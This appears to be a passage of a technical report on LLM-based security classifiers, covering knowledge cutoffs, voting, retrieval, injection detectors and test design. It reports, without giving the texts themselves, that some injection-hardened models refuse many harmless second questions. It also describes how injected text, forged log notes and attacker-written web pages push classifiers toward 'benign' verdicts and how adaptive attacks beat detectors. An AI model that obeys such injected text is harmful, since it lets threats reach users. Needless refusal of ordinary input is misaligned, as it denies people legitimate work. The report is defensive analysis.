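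Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two such dates. It averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. The model's knowledge therefore became patchier nearly two years before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its initial training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a limited amount of newer text.

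That may be right, but 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023, and it would be odd for so many developers to have stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, though not impossible, since xAI's Grok-4 kept answering well until late 2024. Some of Claude's first drop could therefore come from the test.

Other models' scores dropped only once, but at an unexpected time. OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores fell sharply after September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, its answer was September 2021, so asking a model is not a reliable way to find its cutoff.

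GPT-OSS-120B still tried to answer about two-thirds of the questions about the period after September 2023, although the prompt told it to admit when it didn't know. A security classifier usually has even less opportunity to admit ignorance because its prompt demands a label, so it may apply outdated knowledge without warning. Pęzik and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 70B do this when they asked it about lead in factory workers' blood. It relied on older US limits and didn't mention the stricter limit the EU had set in February 2024.

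The benchmark covers general news. A model's training data may include many newspaper articles from a given month but few malware reports, so the model's cutoff for security knowledge could differ from its cutoff for news.

### How to measure the effect of a cutoff

The basic test compares a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff. An item counts as new if its answer became public after the cutoff, even if the item itself is older. For example, researchers may disclose a flaw in 2025 in code that has been online since 2019, so a model's training data may include the code but not the disclosure. Similarly, a malicious package can stay in a registry for months before anyone reports it. If a model has two partial cutoffs, items dated between them don't clearly belong on either side, and it is safer to leave them out.

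If the detection rate falls after the training cutoff, the model may lack knowledge that would have helped with the newer items. It may also have memorised the answers to some of the older ones. If memorisation explains the drop, the model's skill hasn't declined, and the older score overstated how well it would detect new threats. Removing package names, file hashes and vulnerability numbers makes answers harder to recall, though a model might still recognise the code.

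The newer items may also be harder or easier to classify for reasons unrelated to the training cutoff. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the older and newer groups for type of threat, length, source and share of malicious items. A stronger check is to have a second model with a later cutoff judge the same items.

As a made-up example, suppose the older model catches 90% of the threats from 2023 and 75% of those from 2025. A newer model, whose training data cover both years, catches 92% and 86%. The newer model's six-point drop can't come from its cutoff, so the 2025 threats are probably harder. The estimated effect of the older model's cutoff is what remains:

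$$(90-75)-(92-86)=9\text{ points}$$

This works only if the newer model has no other advantage on the 2025 threats, such as being better at reading obfuscated code. A conventional scanner with fixed rules can be a rougher check, since it has no memorised answers, but its rules become outdated too.

### Better results on newer vulnerabilities

*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, presented by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reported that models did better on vulnerabilities newer than their training data, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers asked three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) to rate 384 publicly known vulnerabilities. Half came from before August 2023, the earliest of the models' stated training cutoffs, and half from after the start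 of November 2023, the latest.

The researchers gave the models known vulnerabilities and asked four questions about each to help an organisation decide which to fix first: whether attackers are exploiting it, whether they could automate the attack, how badly it affects the system, and how much harm it could do to the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing. They took the correct answers to the first three from a database kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For the fourth, the prompt described an organisation with low, medium or high stakes, and that level was the correct answer.

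Each model answered 12 styles of prompt three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The average F1 score was 0.393 on the earlier vulnerabilities and 0.437 on the later ones. The table breaks this down by question, averaging the published scores for each question's 36 combinations of model and prompt.

| Question | Before the cutoffs | After the cutoffs | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
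| Exploitation | 0.294 | 0.365 | 35 of 36 |
| Automation | 0.455 | 0.493 | 28 of 36 |
| Technical impact | 0.530 | 0.607 | 30 of 36 |
| Mission and wellbeing | 0.291 | 0.282 | 18 of 36 |

The overall difference has a p-value of 0.075, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7.5% of the time if there were no real difference. The calculation treats all 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent, but they all used the same 384 vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether a different sample of vulnerabilities would give the same result.

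Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that old reports in the training data misled the models. Information about a vulnerability changes as researchers learn more and attackers develop new methods, so a model may have learned several conflicting accounts of an older vulnerability. For a newer one, the model has only the information in the prompt.

If this were the main cause, exploitation should have improved the most, because a vulnerability can go from unexploited to exploited overnight, while the damage it could do to a system usually stays much the same. But technical impact improved by 0.077 and exploitation by 0.071. These results give the explanation little support, though they don't rule it out, because researchers do sometimes revise their estimates of impact.

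Differences between the two samples could produce the gap just as easily. The prompt included a basic description of every vulnerability, but only some had extra information. For example, 256 had notes from a database called AttackerKB, and 20 had an entry from CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. An entry on that list practically gives away the answer to the exploitation question. Al Haddad and colleagues don't report how much of this extra information each sample had.

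They also don't report how often each answer was correct in each half, and F1 depends on this. Suppose a model answers "yes" every time to the question about automation. If "yes" is right for a share $b$ of the vulnerabilities, its precision is $b$, its recall is 1, and its F1 score for "yes" is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This score is 0.57 when $b$ is 40% and 0.62 when $b$ is 45%. A five-point increase in $b$ would therefore raise the score by more than the study's overall gap, even though the model behaves identically. Between two random samples of 192 vulnerabilities, $b$ would differ by at least five points about a third of the time.

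Gemini's results on the fourth question also suggest that the samples differ. Its score fell with all 12 prompts, from an average of 0.40 to 0.36. Outdated reports about vulnerabilities can't easily explain this drop, because the organisations in the prompt were the same for both halves.

Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Al Haddad and colleagues mention a 2019 vulnerability for which CISA lists no exploitation, although a public archive contains working attack code. A model that took this code into account would be marked wrong for a correct answer. Such errors would lower the scores for the earlier half if they are more common among older vulnerabilities, but one example isn't enough to tell whether they are.

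The cutoff dates that separate older vulnerabilities from newer ones are also uncertain. Pęzik and colleagues date Claude 3 Haiku's drop in performance to January 2023, seven months before its stated cutoff, and found drops in February and September 2023 for GPT-4o mini. Some vulnerabilities dated before the cutoff may therefore have been new to these models, which would tend to hide a real effect of the cutoff.

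The prompt in this test described each vulnerability, so the models hardly needed to remember anything. The result is consistent with the idea that a model can rate a newly disclosed vulnerability about as well as an old one when given the details, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise the same flaw in a program without them. Most of the earlier studies that Al Haddad and colleagues discuss found either better results on items from before the training cutoff or negligible differences.

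### Malicious packages from after the cutoff

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, tested GPT-4.1 on an older and a newer collection of PyPI packages. They also tested their own system, PyGuard, which gives GPT-4.1 examples of known behaviour to compare with each package. The table shows the recall of both, and of GuardDog and Bandit4Mal, two scanners with fixed rules.

| Detector | Older packages | Newer packages | Change in points |
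|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 98.4% | 78.8% | −19.6 |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 94.1% | −4.9 |
| GuardDog | 94.4% | 68.1% | −26.3 |
| Bandit4Mal | 48.7% | 94.4% | +45.7 |

GPT-4.1 lost nearly 20 points on the newer packages, which came after its cutoff of June 2024, but the cutoff may not be the cause. GuardDog and Bandit4Mal have no knowledge cutoff, yet GuardDog lost more than GPT-4.1 and Bandit4Mal nearly doubled its recall. The two collections evidently contain quite different kinds of malicious package, and they came from different sources.

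Guo and colleagues describe the newer collection as gathered through July 2024 and treat all of it as later than the cutoff. They don't give publication dates for individual packages, so some could be from before the cutoff.

PyGuard's advantage over GPT-4.1 alone is hard to judge from the table because their recall figures cover different sets of packages. The published numbers of missed packages imply that GPT-4.1 alone judged all 1,097 newer malicious packages, but that PyGuard's recall covers only about 840. If PyGuard had missed all the others, its recall would be about 72%, lower than that of GPT-4.1 alone, though there is no particular reason to expect such a bad result.

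If the advantage is real, it is evidence against missing facts being the main problem, because PyGuard's knowledge came from the older collection. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to describe suspicious code as sequences of actions, and a search program then found 304 patterns that help separate malicious code from harmless code. In one pattern, a program connects to another computer and routes its input and output through the connection, which lets an attacker type commands remotely.

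PyGuard flags a package if its actions match a pattern found only in malicious code. When the match is less clear, it retrieves the most similar harmless and malicious examples and has GPT-4.1 compare them with the new code. Neither step gives the model information about recent attacks, but a record of older behaviour helped, as it did with the fynloski file.

### Keeping a classifier up to date

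Retrieval is the simplest remedy for missing facts. The system searches an outside source, such as a vulnerability database or the phishing allowlist described earlier, and adds the result to the prompt. The model doesn't change, so a new fact is available as soon as someone adds it to the source.

Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model that triggers its own searches may not detect that a question depends on recent information. Ordinary software can avoid this by looking up every item. The source it searches may still be incomplete, as it was for later versions of the malicious ESLint add-on.

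To keep up with drift, a classifier needs new examples more than new facts. Ma and colleagues built LLMalware around a database of known Android apps. GPT-4o extracts each new app's behaviour from a sandbox report, and other software combines this with the features that conventional detectors use. The system then finds similar apps in the database by three measures and takes the majority label. Each month, the researchers added 50 newly labelled apps, choosing those least like the ones already in the database.

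Ma and colleagues emphasise speed, but the time saved matters little for a monthly update. Adding 800 apps to the database took 0.0045 seconds, compared with 354 seconds to retrain a competing detector. The harder part is finding out which apps are malicious, and both systems needed the same 50 labels.

By the fifth year, LLMalware's lead in F1 over the three best competitors, summed month by month, was about 2.1, or an average of about 0.035 a month over roughly 60 months. Some of that lead may come from LLMalware's wider range of features rather than its database. The apps date from 2020 to 2025, but the researchers didn't compare results before and after GPT-4o's cutoff, so the test doesn't show whether the cutoff mattered.

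Retraining helps a conventional classifier, but it doesn't always fully make up for outdated training data. When Saul and colleagues retrained their decision tree every month, adding 1% of the previous month's files with correct labels, its average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* reports tests of several conventional classifiers on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Retraining on all the data from earlier years made the classifiers harder to fool with small deliberate changes, but they were still easier to fool than when the training and test apps came from the same year.

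Retraining an LLM is much more expensive, and further training can erase some of what it learned earlier. Customers of a hosted model usually have to wait for the provider's next version, which may cover recent threats better but may also give different verdicts on old ones.

New rules take less work, since an LLM can draft one from a single sandbox report and ordinary software can check it against harmless files before anyone relies on it. Trident's results come from rules that stayed fixed for a year. Saul and colleagues didn't test how much better it would do if they added rules each month, or how many new samples that would take. Someone would also have to recognise those samples as malicious first, and a threat that resembles nothing in the existing rules could do damage before then.

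## How should a verdict be used when it can vary, be steered or be out of date?

An operator should use an LLM's verdict to treat an item as more suspicious, but not to clear it unless ordinary software can confirm the reason for clearing it. This rule causes more false alarms and takes more analyst time. Better settings can't replace it, because a fix for one of the three failures (inconsistent verdicts, injected instructions and outdated knowledge) often makes another worse.

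### When voting helps the attacker

Voting is the obvious remedy for inconsistent verdicts. If each run detects a threat with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of five runs detects it with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each run independently detects a threat with probability $p=0.9$, the majority of five runs detects it 99.1% of the time. If injected text lowers $p$ to 0.4, the majority detects it only 31.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run. Voting makes the more likely verdict win more often, and after the injection the more likely verdict is wrong.

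A perfectly repeatable classifier at temperature zero is the extreme case of this. If the label is the only token the model generates, $p=0.9$ at $T=1$ means that "malicious" scores 2.2 higher than "benign", and $p=0.4$ means that it scores 0.4 lower. At $T=0$, the classifier would always catch the original file and miss the one with injected text. The table adds harmless items that a single run flags 2% of the time.

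| Rule | Threat flagged | Threat with injected text flagged | Harmless item flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | 99.1% | 31.7% | 0.01% |
| At least 1 of 5 runs | Over 99.9% | 92.2% | 9.6% |
| Repeatable, temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes that all items of a kind have the same chance of being flagged. If the chance differs between items (overdispersion), a classifier with repeatable verdicts would flag some harmless items every time.

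A split vote is a useful warning. If each run has a 40% chance of flagging an attacked file ($p=0.4$), all five runs agree less than 9% of the time. An operator who sends split votes to an analyst would then miss only the 7.8% of attacked files that get five "benign" verdicts. But a company that checks 20,000 mostly harmless links a day would have about 1,900 split votes to review, which at two minutes each is 64 hours of work a day. A stronger injection that lowered $p$ to 2% would also defeat the rule, because all five runs would agree on "benign" 90% of the time.

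### Pinned models and outside facts

Customers can often pin a model, which means requesting a fixed version instead of the provider's latest. This stops upgrades from changing verdicts, but the model's knowledge grows more out of date. A model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 would be 21 months out of date by October 2026. It would also keep any weakness to injected text that attackers had discovered in the meantime.

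A reasonable compromise is to pin the model between planned upgrades and try each new version alongside the old one. If two runs of the old version disagree on 40 of 1,000 recent items, and the old and new versions disagree on 90, then noise would explain roughly 40 of those 90 differences and the upgrade about 50. Analysts would still have to examine the items to see which version was right. Running both versions also doubles the number of model calls during the trial.

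Retrieval can make up for a pinned model's ageing knowledge, but it adds text to the prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends grounding a model's output in current, authoritative sources. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's latest list of the ten main risks includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many retrieval systems use to find relevant text.

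For example, a package scanner might search the web for the name of a new malicious package. The attacker chose that name and may have written everything the search returns, including the documentation, a project website and a few favorable forum posts. The model could then mistake the attacker's claims for independent confirmation, which may persuade it more than a comment in the file would.

It is safer to have ordinary software look up specific facts in a source the attacker can't edit, and pass only those facts to the model. These might be the date a domain first appeared or the library versions that a known flaw affects. However, the model then has less context, and someone has to maintain the source. New items will often have no entry, which the system shouldn't treat as a sign that they are harmless.

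Retrieval also makes verdicts harder to reproduce. The system may classify a file as benign on Monday and malicious on Tuesday because someone updated the database overnight. The new verdict may well be correct, but an investigator can explain the change only if the system saved what it retrieved.

### Is a repeatable classifier easier to attack?

Repeatability makes testing easier for an attacker. If a repeatable classifier labels a file "benign" once, an identical copy will get the same verdict from any victim with the same set-up. If the classifier uses random sampling, a single "benign" verdict is much weaker evidence that the file will get through again. But the attacker can submit the file 20 times and estimate how often it gets through, so randomness makes testing take more submissions without preventing it.

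Randomness also gives the attacker more chances. Suppose a mail filter catches a phishing page 90% of the time and checks each message separately. If the attacker sends the link to 20 employees, the chance that at least one message gets through is

$$1-0.9^{20}=88\%$$

A repeatable filter that catches the page once catches it in all 20 messages.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about machine-learning defences in general, finding that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying and that defences often don't need it. By contrast, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reported that adding randomness to both the training and use of random forests, which combine many decision trees, made them harder to evade on intrusion and spam data.

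The two findings may be compatible. Yang's argument starts from spammers guessing which features a filter uses. An operator can make guessing harder by keeping the prompt, model and rules secret, and the classifier's verdicts can still be repeatable. Withholding the model's explanation from whoever submitted the item also helps, since writing the tailored comments described earlier required reading the detector's reasoning. But this would make it harder for honest developers to correct a false alarm.

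Secrecy and limits on submissions give only modest protection. OWASP's *Input threats* calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute. But an attacker can prepare the attack on a similar model without querying the target. OWASP also warns that rate limits may be unsuitable for security monitoring that has to analyse all traffic.

Repeatability seems worth having on balance, because the defender needs it to tell whether a change to the prompt fixed a missed attack or the next run went better by chance.

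### Raising alarms without dismissing them

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The author of a file has no authority to certify it as safe, so under this rule a model that has just read the file has no such authority either.

An operator can apply the rule by letting the LLM add alarms to those from conventional detectors but not remove any. Injected text then can't push recall below what the conventional detectors achieve alone. However, this also produces more false alarms. In the Trident experiment, letting Gemini add to the decision tree's alarms could have raised the false positive rate from 0.10% to 8.9%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 48% to about 1%. An LLM with so many false alarms would be more useful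 for deciding which existing alarms analysts should examine first.

Forbidding an LLM to dismiss alerts gives up most of the labour it was supposed to save in triage. The triage system described in the first section spared analysts about 30 false alarms a day, but it also closed more than a third of the alerts that contained evidence of a real attack. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing those 30 false alarms would take five hours a day. For most organisations, that would probably be better than missing so many attacks.

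As a compromise, Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model should cite the specific fields that support a benign judgement and recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence. For serious alerts, they would treat its output only as advice.

Suppose someone runs an administrator's tool at night, and the model recommends closing the resulting alert because of planned maintenance. Software could look up the maintenance ticket and check that its time and computer match those in the alert. A forged note in a log field would fail this check unless it cited a real, matching ticket. The operator has to connect the ticket system to this software, and alerts about undocumented maintenance stay open. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the proposal.

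### Fixed rules beside the model

David C's advice to limit what the system can do relies on safeguards outside the LLM. Infosecurity Magazine reports similar advice from OWASP, which tells developers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. An automated attacker revised its text over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Of nine defence configurations, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each reply before delivering it prevented all leaks, across 15,000 attacks.

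That result applies only partly to security classifiers. Code can search a reply for a known secret, but a wrong "benign" verdict looks exactly like a right one. Rules can still check the inspected item itself, for example by flagging a login page whose domain isn't on the brand's allowlist or a script with hundreds of notices addressed to AI reviewers. But these rules need maintenance and raise false alarms too, as Trident's did.

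Fixed rules can also make the decisions that don't require a language model. In their study of agent skills, Liu and colleagues assigned each of 14 patterns a fixed severity. Hidden instructions count as high severity, for example, and a dependency without a fixed version counts as low. The system rates a skill by its most severe pattern. A model may still detect a pattern on one run and miss it on the next, but the same set of findings always leads to the same rating. Their scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%, so it missed more than one in six vulnerable skills.

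### Missing and uncertain verdicts

In the earlier mail-filter example, failing closed would hold 200 messages a day. Retrying each link once would add 200 calls and a short delay, but if the invalid replies were random errors, only about two messages would still be held. Text that causes a refusal would probably cause another on the retry, so a repeated failure is more suspicious than a single one.

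An attacker could flood the queue by causing errors. A limit on held messages per sender would stop one account from filling it, but attackers can use many accounts. Another option is to send items without a valid LLM verdict to a conventional scanner and hold only those it can't clear. This reduces the delay but lets through any malicious items the scanner misses.

A third label, "uncertain", covers items for which neither "malicious" nor "benign" is justified. Where possible, ordinary software rather than the model should assign it, for example when votes split, when a file was too long for the model to read in full, or when the verdict depends on a fact that the lookup didn't find. Asking the model whether it is certain is less reliable, because injected text can affect that answer too.

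Labeling an item "uncertain" is useful only if the operator has decided what happens to it next. If the system releases unreviewed items after an hour, it still fails open. If every uncertain item goes to an analyst, the workload can easily reach the 64 hours a day in the voting example. The operator can instead restrict the item, for instance by delivering an email with its links disabled. This inconveniences some recipients but doesn't require an analyst for every message.

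### Human review and records

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance that covers AI in cyber defence. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes AI that separates real threats from noise and suggests responses. It warns that AI can give confident but wrong answers and that organisations will have to keep evaluating whether the technology is mature enough for their needs. The National Law Review says the draft stresses human oversight. The advice may change, because NIST's web page *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses a new name for the project, lists the comments as still under review.

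A reviewer has to see the evidence to correct a wrong verdict. In the log experiment, an analyst who read only the model's summaries would have repeated its errors. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend showing where each piece of text came from. An analyst could then see that a reassuring "administrator's note" arrived in a visitor's web request.

Asking people to review more verdicts doesn't always lead to better review. Liu and colleagues mention consent fatigue, in which people who face too many permission requests stop considering each one. Analysts who get a hundred false alarms for every real one may also stop considering each alarm.

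Analysts can re-examine a random sample of closed alerts to estimate how many attacks the system dismisses, but this takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 300 alerts take 25 hours. Even if analysts find no attacks in that sample, attacks could still make up as much as 1% of all closed alerts. For a team that closes 1,000 alerts a day, that would be up to ten missed attack alerts daily.

A disputed verdict is hard to review from the label alone. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends keeping a record that links each output to the exact input, model version and settings. For a security classifier, the input includes the text the model received after trimming and anything the system retrieved. The record should also contain the model's raw reply, the results of any rules and the final action.

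David C adds that attackers usually have to refine their text, so records of failed attempts may expose an attack early. But full records contain private emails and live malware, so the operator has to protect them. At 1 MB per link, the company in the earlier example would also have to store about 7.3 TB a year.

Good records let an investigator reconstruct how the system reached a verdict, but not necessarily reproduce the verdict. A customer of a hosted model can't recreate the batch of requests that the server was processing at the time, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model.

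### Detectors of injected text

Some operators run a separate detector that looks for injected text before the main model reads the item. This detector is also a classifier, with its own recall and false positive rate. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that these defences often react to superficial features of known attacks rather than to their intent.

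They tested five detectors on 3,978 ordinary, harmless prompts. They also used 113 harmless prompts with added words common in attacks, then removed those words and retested the prompts. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
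| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the jump between the first two columns, which compare different prompts. The jump is largest for LakeraGuard, at 49 points, but removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so something else about the 113 prompts must explain most of the jump. The words mattered more for ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell by 30 points when they were removed, and they caused most of PromptGuard2's few false alarms.

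False alarms could be a worse problem in security work, because words such as "sudo" and "override" are common in ordinary administration scripts. Even PromptGuard2's false-alarm rate of 7.4% would mean 1,480 false alarms a day on 20,000 harmless links.

Training the main model to resist injection can have similar side effects. When Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 two harmless questions in one prompt on a general-knowledge test, it refused the second question 4% of the time before training with a method called StruQ and 90% afterwards. A security classifier usually places the inspected item after the operator's instructions, so a model that behaves this way might refuse many ordinary files. A Mistral model trained with another method, SecAlign, also refused many second questions, but it refused none of the 113 prompts with attack-related words.

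These detectors do worse against attackers who revise their text after each failure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for AI agents. With a small Qwen3 model, the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time with fixed text and 41.8% with adaptive text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it tested, even when several worked together, though detectors still blocked some unsophisticated attacks. One successful text resembled a routine company policy, so a search for suspicious phrases would probably miss it.

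An injection detector is therefore useful as another source of alarms, but a clean result from it shouldn't raise confidence in the main classifier's "benign" verdict.

### An adequate test

The test should cover the whole system, including trimming, lookups, rules and the final action, because any of these can change the outcome. The table gives a possible design for measuring all three failures.

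| Items | Number | Versions of each | Runs of each version | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats disclosed before the cutoff | 300 | 4 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Threats disclosed after the cutoff | 300 | 4 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary harmless items | 3,000 | 1 | 5 | 15,000 |
| Harmless items with suspicious wording | 300 | 1 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Threats for an adaptive attacker | 50 | Up to 100 | 1 | Up to 5,000 |

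The four versions of each threat are the original, one with neutral text added, one with a plausible false claim added, and one with added text meant to prevent a valid verdict. The neutral text should be as long as the injected text, so that the operator can separate the effect of the injected text's meaning from that of its length. The operator should also match the two groups of threats and have a model with a later cutoff judge them, for the reasons given in the previous section.

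With 300 threats and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. A difference in recall between the older and newer threats would have to exceed roughly 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Running the test five times shows how often verdicts change, but the sample is still 300 threats, not 1,500. The report should give the number of items whose verdicts changed between runs as well as the average recall.

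The harmless items should come from the operator's own traffic, including large files and unfamiliar websites, and some should date from after the model's cutoff. Even if none of the 3,000 raises an alarm, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, if 0.1% of all items are malicious and the model catches 90% of them, fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. The 300 harmless items with suspicious wording, such as real training exercises and administration scripts, show whether a defence against injection also flags harmless text.

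A test should give the adaptive attacker enough attempts. In the test with hidden secrets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all of them within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed them all too, so a short test would have made it look safe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to make an attack work with any randomness fixed before trying it under different random choices. For an LLM, the tester should also repeat each successful attack several times, since an inconsistent classifier may have missed the threat by chance.

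The operator should count refusals and malformed replies separately, and record the model version, prompt, settings and date.

The design needs up to 33,500 model calls, which would cost about $2,100 at the $0.063 per scan that Snyk paid for Claude Opus 4.6. A slow scanner such as CHASE, which takes four and a half minutes per package, would need 105 days to run them one after another, so the operator would have to run many in parallel. Labelling would probably cost more than the calls, because experts have to confirm that thousands of supposedly harmless items are harmless.

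Operators should retest the classifier whenever they change the model, prompt or trimming method. Even if they change nothing, they should add new threats to the test every few months and rerun a fixed sample of old items. If accuracy drops only on the new threats, the classifier is probably going out of date. Verdicts on the old sample that change by more than the usual noise would suggest a change on the provider's side.
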